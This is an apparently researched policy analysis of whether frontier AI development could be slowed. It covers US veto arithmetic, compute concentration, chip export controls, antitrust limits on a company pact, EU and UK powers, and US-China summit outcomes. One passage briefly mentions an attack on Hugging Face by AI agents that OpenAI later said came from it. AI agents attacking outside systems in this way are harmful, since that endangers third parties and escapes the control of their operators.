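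The Congress elected in the 3 November midterms will sit from January 2027, and Trump, who can veto any bill, remains in office until January 2029. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Passing a law to limit the pace of AI development against his wishes would therefore take as many senators as a treaty, plus two-thirds of the House. Congress also cannot negotiate with Beijing on his behalf. It can hold hearings, demand documents and put money for testing and verification into spending bills that a president would be reluctant to veto. In a November report on Amodei's principles, Stanton wrote that Democrats were already considering more oversight.

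The Accord gives legislators one opening to make the four layers compulsory. Its signatories, including Trump, accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, so he could not easily call such a bill an attack on the industry. The law would give auditors a legal right to work inside American companies, and Congress could later give them a limit to enforce.

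## Whether an international effort needs the United States

Washington's refusals would matter much less if AI companies or other governments could slow frontier AI without the United States. That depends on who has the chips, who makes them, and whose laws the frontier companies have to obey.

### Compute and models

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a report based on Epoch's data by the Taiwanese news service Sunmedia (2026). If every other country had stopped adding chips for those six months, the world would still have gained more than three quarters as much compute as it did.

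Ownership is about as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries, but the owners are still subject to American law. Dror Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

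A small share of compute can still be a lot of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so a tenth of it would be about 1.7 million. xAI's Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with 100,000. China's chips are spread over many owners and customers, and Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. But a determined government could probably gather enough chips for a frontier training run. A limit would therefore have to include the United States to cover most of the frontier, and other countries as well to avoid leaving them room to catch up.

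### The chip supply chain

Washington also has influence over chips that other countries buy. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on suppliers in several countries.

| Stage | Main companies | Home | Washington's main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Export licences |
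| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | American software and equipment in its factories |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML | Netherlands | American parts, and agreement with the Dutch government |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Tokyo Electron | Japan | Agreement with the Japanese government |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | U.S. rules on foreign products made with American technology |

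Under U.S. export controls, a company that wants to send a listed chip to a listed destination must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refuse. The rules identify chips mainly by performance, so a new name doesn't exempt a product. The controls can also apply to foreign sellers. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can cover a chip made abroad if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of such a rule.

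The United States still needed the Netherlands and Japan to help keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. In October 2022 it barred American companies from selling the equipment there, but the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could have taken over much of the business. American officials negotiated with both governments over the following months, and the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September. The Dutch government had kept ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, and the Dutch government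 took over the licensing of those machines a year later.

This is the closest the United States has come to anchoring an international effort in AI policy. It imposed controls first, at a cost to its own toolmakers, and the Netherlands and Japan followed within a year. However, both are allies that rely on American protection, and both knew that Washington could try to restrict their companies without their consent. The controls also restrained China rather than the countries that adopted them, so Dutch and Japanese companies lost sales, but no Dutch or Japanese laboratory had to give up its research. The episode is good evidence that the United States can get suppliers to join an arrangement to restrict chips, but much weaker evidence that it can get a rival to join one.

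### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could still rent one in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those that take on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already provide significant compute to these companies have 90 days, until mid-February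 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American companies.

Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed for ordinary training, those chips would take between five and six weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any training run. The U.S. government is therefore already asking companies around the world to track computing on a scale relevant to even the strictest pacing proposal.

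The rule would still be an awkward basis for pacing. It depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what the customer trains, and it doesn't limit how many chips an American company can use. It also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing, including its controls on model weights, which might have been useful to a country that wanted to keep the strongest models from spreading.

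Restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be around a million H100s, within Epoch's range.

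Even leaky export controls have held China back, because its own industry cannot yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The United States can therefore make it slower and more expensive for other countries to reach the frontier, and no other country clearly has the same power over it.

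### What the companies could agree among themselves

The companies are the most obvious candidates. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, agreed to wait the same length of time between generations of models, they could slow most frontier development without any government's involvement. The main legal obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

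American courts judge many agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They usually treat agreements to limit output this way too. Lawfare points out that a joint pause would look much like a limit on output, because rival companies would be promising one another not to build or launch anything new. If a court saw it that way, the companies would lose without being able to argue that the pause was necessary.

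They might also lose under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Supporters of pacing make a similar argument about AI.

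In his September essay, Amodei said companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. Chris Lehane, who heads policy at OpenAI, said a day later that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

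On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on these public remarks and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's question about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They want three times their damages and an order to stop. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) reports their claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

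The plaintiffs do not argue that the safety fears are fake, and they don't need to. They may still struggle to show that the four companies agreed to anything. Several executives have said that slower progress would be good, but that is not an agreement to slow down, and Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait by itself. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the details that would turn a shared opinion into a workable limit.

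### An exemption or guidance

The proposals for relief differ widely in scope. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would let AI companies share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations over it. Neither measure would let companies slow down together. Companies have also asked both Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

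The administration's term for the request, "moat-digging", means building defences against new competitors, and matches Sacks's earlier complaint about regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, also doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more regulation and relief from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are less contradictory than he suggests, since a company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably accept either a rule or a lawful agreement. Critics with little sympathy for the administration share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington.

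Antitrust experts mostly prefer agency guidance to an exemption from Congress. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several of them suggest that the Justice Department and the FTC tell companies, on request, whether a planned collaboration would raise antitrust problems. One expert says industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another worries that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency can easily amend its guidance. Only one of the quoted experts seems open to a formal exemption.

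Guidance would probably be enough for much of the cooperation that companies need to develop tools. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling resources, and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from such useful work. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver implies. One of the Chamber's experts recommends a standard-setting organisation, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have already promised to meet about common standards.

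The experts' advice works less well for a joint slowdown. When the Justice Department answers such a request, it says only whether it intends to sue. Private plaintiffs can still sue, so a favorable letter would not have prevented the September lawsuit. An exemption could stop such suits, but nobody would enforce the companies' agreement. A law requiring every company to wait 60 or 90 days would solve both problems, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement, and the government can punish violators. One of the Chamber's experts reaches the same conclusion out of distrust of the developers, and would regulate frontier AI before harm occurs instead of relaxing antitrust law.

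Companies can therefore slow down individually, or develop tools together, without much help from the U.S. government. A binding agreement among them needs at least the government's permission, and would probably need the backing of U.S. law to be reliable.

### What Europe and Britain could do

The European Union has the strongest legal powers outside the United States and China. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including American ones on the European market. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce serious risks and, if necessary, take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which gives the Commission a threshold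 and a reason to measure training runs.

These powers could make companies more careful, but they would do little to pace frontier development. The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could keep its newest model in California, use it to design the next one, and offer Europeans an older model that meets every requirement. If the Commission asked for too much, the company could also stop selling its best models in Europe, which would reduce its revenue but not prevent it from training new ones.

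The EU also feels the pressure that the July signatories described. Brookings reported that in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. Those obligations cover uses such as hiring, not frontier training, but a bloc that delays rules for its own market is unlikely to volunteer for a slowdown that its competitors might ignore.

Britain has more technical expertise than legal power. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models that companies provide voluntarily. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute could develop much of what the July statement asks for. In 2025, for instance, it started a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners that included Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic. None of this required a decision from the White House.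 But the institute has no power to make an American company hand over a model or stop a training run.

### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are countries that have some influence in world affairs but cannot set the terms alone, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the larger European states. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together so that they would not have to live by rules the great powers made. Supporters of pacing have adapted this idea, suggesting that a coalition could agree on limits among its own members, build inspection tools, and use trade to press the United States and China to join.

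Members would have little frontier development of their own to limit, since everyone outside the United States and China has received only about 18% of new AI compute since 2022. Their strength is in the supply chain. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. If Taiwan stopped shipping leading chips, American companies would run short of new ones within months. Withholding ASML's machines would take longer to have an effect, because existing factories could keep running.

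The governments with this power have strong reasons not to use it against Washington. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all depend on the United States for their security, Taiwan most of all. Their companies also sell much of their output to American customers and use American parts and software, so Washington could retaliate quickly. Even a successful boycott would leave American companies with the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so a general cut-off would probably hurt China more. Beijing might therefore see the coalition as another American restriction.

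The coalition could still be useful if it did not try to coerce anyone. Several governments could pay for the same inspection equipment, agree on how to measure a model's capabilities, and offer a neutral place for American and Chinese engineers to test the results.

### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations has more members, but they agree less on what they want. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July 2026, the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Brookings. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. During the preparations, governments put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government still trying to get access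 to AI may see a slowdown as a way to keep it behind.

The dialogue can spread information, and a UN scientific panel of 40 experts gave it a first report. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The dialogue would need new instructions from the General Assembly before it could negotiate or supervise anything like a pacing agreement.

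### Whether these governments would follow a U.S. lead

Many countries already follow the United States when it proposes to build more AI. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 34 other countries signed a joint statement with Washington on what Brookings calls a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined the supply-chain initiative, and Taiwan separately endorsed its principles. It is easier to join an initiative that offers chips and investment than one that asks for restraint, but the summit shows that European governments will sign AI documents with this administration even though they regulate AI very differently at home.

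If the United States supported pacing, most of these governments would have little to lose by agreeing, and they would benefit from any reduction in the risks. They have few frontier companies to restrain, so their support would mainly help with inspection, supply chains and legitimacy.

American chip policy has also given other governments reasons for caution. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, but after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS had presumed it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China until its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased those sales in January 2026. By May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had reminded sellers that Chinese companies need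 licences even for their offices abroad. The November rule then put new restrictions on Singapore, Brazil and three other countries while favouring American companies there.

A data centre operator in Singapore could well conclude that Washington uses security rules to win business, and Singapore's government might say the same about a pacing agreement that Americans wrote. Governments that had changed their laws to match American controls would also worry about being left with the cost when American policy changed again. They would be more likely to trust a pacing proposal that restricted American companies first and gave foreign inspectors a role.

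### Limits and tools

An effective limit on frontier development seems impossible without U.S. support. Most of the compute and most of the leading companies are in the United States, and foreign regulators cannot regulate a model that stays inside an American laboratory. The companies also cannot safely make a binding agreement among themselves unless the law permits it, so U.S. support would have to include a change in the law.

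Britain, the EU and a few middle powers have the money and engineers to start developing methods of measuring models and detecting large training runs without the U.S. government, and American companies can lend them models and equipment. The U.S. government could still limit this work. Engineers who wanted to test a monitoring device with Chinese colleagues might need an export licence to share technical details of an Nvidia chip, and only Washington can order an American data centre to admit inspectors. Even so, other countries could probably build a good prototype that a future U.S. government could build on if it wanted to pace frontier development.

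## Whether China would join

If U.S. law slowed American companies, Chinese companies would have time to catch up, and Congress would probably repeal the law once they began to. An effective limit therefore needs China's agreement too. Nobody knows how the Chinese government would respond to an American offer to slow down, because the U.S. government has never made one.

### What each side fears

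The United States leads in AI and fears losing that lead, while China fears an agreement that would keep it behind. A rule that eases one of these fears tends to worsen the other.

If Chinese models are six months behind and every company waits the same length of time, they stay six months behind. If the two governments instead agree that nobody may go beyond the best American model at the time of the agreement, American companies stop at once, while Chinese companies continue until they reach that ceiling, closing the gap within about six months. Amodei's speed limit is therefore easier for Washington to accept, and Plan A's shared ceiling is easier for Beijing.

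Negotiators could look for a compromise, such as making American companies wait 90 days and Chinese companies 60. The gap would then shrink by a month with each generation of models, but Congress seems very unlikely to vote for such terms.

The American lead in compute makes a deal harder to reach. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China. If a one-year pause stopped training but let both countries keep building data centres at those rates, American companies would resume training with a larger hardware lead than before. China could ask for a limit on data centres too, but the United States would then be giving up its greatest advantage.

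Each government also has reason to suspect the other of secret work. If both promised to pause, six months of secret work could let China catch up or let the United States double its lead. American companies already use models they have not released, so Chinese officials cannot judge the American frontier from products on sale. American officials have a similar problem, because the Chinese government could gather chips for a secret project.

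### How far behind China is

The most recent estimate of the gap is about three months. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated it on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare the best closed models available to the public with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download.

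Other estimates are larger. In October, Epoch AI found that downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Sacks estimated in June that the gap was six to nine months for AI in general. The figures measure different things, so they don't show that China halved the gap between June and December. They also leave out unreleased models on both sides.

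If the gap really is three months, a single 90-day wait that only American companies observed could erase the whole lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait could do so after seven generations. Both are worst cases that assume a waiting company makes no other progress, but the risk can make Washington less willing to sign. A small gap can also make Beijing more willing, because a joint slowdown is less unfair to China if it means accepting a three-month disadvantage instead of a nine-month one.

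China is much further behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks, said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments sometimes described the results differently.

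| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Informal confirmation that talks on AI would follow | Agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for incidents | A China-U.S. AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for incidents |
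| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi's call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold the talks, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet made a formal announcement, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the talks in interviews and other remarks.

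In September, Xi made a state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant lines of the two governments' statements together, and they match closely, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own English statement. The difference in wording hardly matters for a series of talks, but a pacing agreement would need both governments to use the same definition of the systems it covered.

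The incident channel is the most practical result of that summit. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

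An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious test. OpenAI took five days after Hugging Face's disclosure to say it was the source. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the U.S. government was responsible. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not stop the company that sent the agents from continuing to train its next model.

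### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described his hopes for the third summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A second account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), states that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

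The leaders then met for an hour in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi proposes that the two countries coordinate against safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. The account does not include a reply from Trump.

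BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The article also said that they had discussed superintelligence, without defining it. It did not explain what the guardrails were, and the phrase does not appear in the Chinese account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, at the same APEC summit, opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. It would be unwise to infer much from "minimum guardrails" until one of the governments publishes terms.

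Bessent reported a more specific result the day after the meeting, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, since militaries carry out many operations and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the 2024 statement was clearer, because "major" and "involved" could be read in many ways, while the meaning of "nuclear weapon" is well understood. For example, an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets by pressing a button would count as involved. Both governments also confirmed the 2024 statement, whereas Xinhua's account of Shenzhen contains nothing specific about military decisions.

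The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* observed that by May 2026 little further cooperation had followed the promise on nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give a computer control of its nuclear weapons. Bessent seemed to see the newer promise in the same way, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". Because pacing would directly affect competition, neither promise is much evidence that the two governments could agree on it.

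The results of the three summits include no capability threshold, waiting period or limit on training to slow AI development. Both countries could keep every promise and still train new models as fast as they liked. The exchange on testing could help later, because the two governments would need a common way to measure models before they could agree on a threshold.

### The November talks and the G20

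China and the United States had already discussed AI before their leaders created the Super Intelligence Dialogue. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a recent round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That explains why both governments wrote of a "next" exchange in November.

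It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and he may have counted the discussions there as part of it. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month. The article suggests that the dialogue next discuss the duties developers should have before they release a system. Those duties are a sensible subject, but like the American order of June 2026, they would affect releases more than development.

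Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. On 5 December, Trump said that Xi would come, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade is likely to take up much of the meeting. The two governments have yet to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

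The United States had also cut back the wider G20 agenda by July, as Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. This could leave the two leaders more time to discuss AI, but neither government has announced a proposal on pacing.

### Who would negotiate

Neither government has a single agency that could both negotiate a pacing agreement and carry it out. When the two countries held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the American delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the main economic planning agency, the internet regulator and a Communist Party office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

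The delegations were also poorly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade as a result. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the talks modest.

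Trade officials have been in charge more recently. Bessent handled the 2026 talks for the United States, and the first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations. In October, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department, which she did not name.

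Trade officials know how to bargain and can offer concessions on tariffs or chips, but they do not run AI laboratories or inspect data centres. Bessent would need the Commerce Department's help with export controls and model testing, and he has acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. A Chinese negotiator would probably need help from at least the industry ministry and the internet regulator.

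For now, only the two leaders can settle such disputes. That can speed up an agreement, but it also ties it to them personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He meant it as reassurance, but his term ends in January 2029. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two men (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

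### What China has asked for

During a visit to the White House in September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi sounds more worried about AI than Trump does, but he did not ask for slower development at the White House or in Shenzhen. A government could demand human control over how AI systems are used while trying to build those systems first. The demand is also easy for China to make, because China is behind and any American restraint that followed would help it catch up.

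Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives a more detailed idea of what Beijing wanted from the November talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. It listed three subjects: a common way of grading risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control; rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report; and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI.

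This agenda is more demanding than anything Washington has published, because consequences for failing to report would go well beyond a telephone line. It did not include pacing, although a shared definition of a serious loss of control could become the trigger for a later slowdown.

China's preferred forum is a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it to other leaders at that year's APEC summit. The Chinese government has presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries as well as manage the risks. Because the organisation aims to spread AI, it seems poorly suited to overseeing an agreement to slow it, though it could perhaps host inspectors. Beijing would also find it easier to join an arrangement that it had helped to design. But a U.S. administration that rejects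 global governance of AI is unlikely to accept it through a Chinese organisation.

Some Chinese experts go further than the government. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, called in February 2026 for cooperation on catastrophic risks. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had asked in January for a revival of the official talks with the United States. These calls suggest that some people in Beijing would be ready to argue for an American proposal, though neither is a statement of policy.

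China also wants more control over its own technology. On 16 October its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

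Like the American controls, these would not slow development at home. They could even hinder a pacing agreement, since Chinese engineers might need a licence to share technical details with foreign inspectors. But they would give Beijing practice in deciding which AI systems matter most and making companies report what they do with them.

China's main complaint is about American chip controls. When the United States introduced them in October 2022, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its dominance in science and technology. In March 2023, Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. A Chinese official who believes this could easily see an American proposal to slow AI down as another attempt to contain China. That suspicion would have some merit if the proposal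 kept the American lead and the chip controls in place.

### Whether slowing down would let China win

The most common argument against pacing is that China would use the time to overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models and methods, so they would slow down if American companies did. They can train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and adopt techniques once others have shown that they work.

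How long an American lead would last after a slowdown depends partly on how much Chinese progress relies on copying. Let *s* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American work, and let *r* be the speed of American progress after the slowdown, as a fraction of its earlier speed. If the two countries were advancing equally fast before the slowdown, Chinese progress falls to 1 − *s* + *sr* of its earlier speed. The gap closes at the difference between the two speeds, (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*), so a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/[(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)] months.

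The table shows how long the lead would last if American companies alone cut their speed by half.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American work | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Four fifths | 30 months | 60 months |

Nobody knows the true share. Gan's illustrative figure, that a follower would take a year to close a six-month gap after the leader stops, corresponds to a share of one half. Some indirect evidence suggests the share is large. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the American compute, which would be difficult if following took as much compute as leading. But more efficient algorithms, some of them Chinese, could explain part of this.

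The calculation is also too favorable to the AI Futures Project because it assumes that Chinese companies would slow down as soon as American companies did. They could first copy what American companies had already done, and would run short of things to copy only as they caught up. Copying is therefore a better reason to think that China would struggle to get far ahead than to think that it would stay behind. This addresses the fear that China would win outright, but the United States could still lose its lead.

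Automated research could weaken the reply further. If Chinese models became able to do most AI research themselves, their makers would depend less on American ideas. That would happen at about the time the July signatories expect a slowdown to be most necessary. An earlier slowdown would be safer in this respect but harder to justify to the public.

How American companies slow down would also affect their lead over China. If they kept developing new models but released them later, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and the American lead might grow. Requiring companies to publish their algorithms, as Plan A does, would make copying easier. Plan A makes sense only if China joins the agreement, but a short wait between model generations could start without China.

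Washington could use such a wait to test how Beijing would respond. It could impose a 60-day wait once and announce that it would repeat the wait only if China imposed one on its own companies. The United States would risk at most two months of its lead. Beijing could probably enforce a matching wait, since it already requires companies to file their algorithms and assess their security before offering chatbots to the public. But Roussel and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect refusal, because a country that is behind may see the leader's pause as a chance to overtake, especially when the lead is only three months.

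### Talks alongside export controls

Amodei would combine safety talks with export controls, which hold China back and so give American companies more room to slow down. Bessent similarly told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the promise on military decisions.

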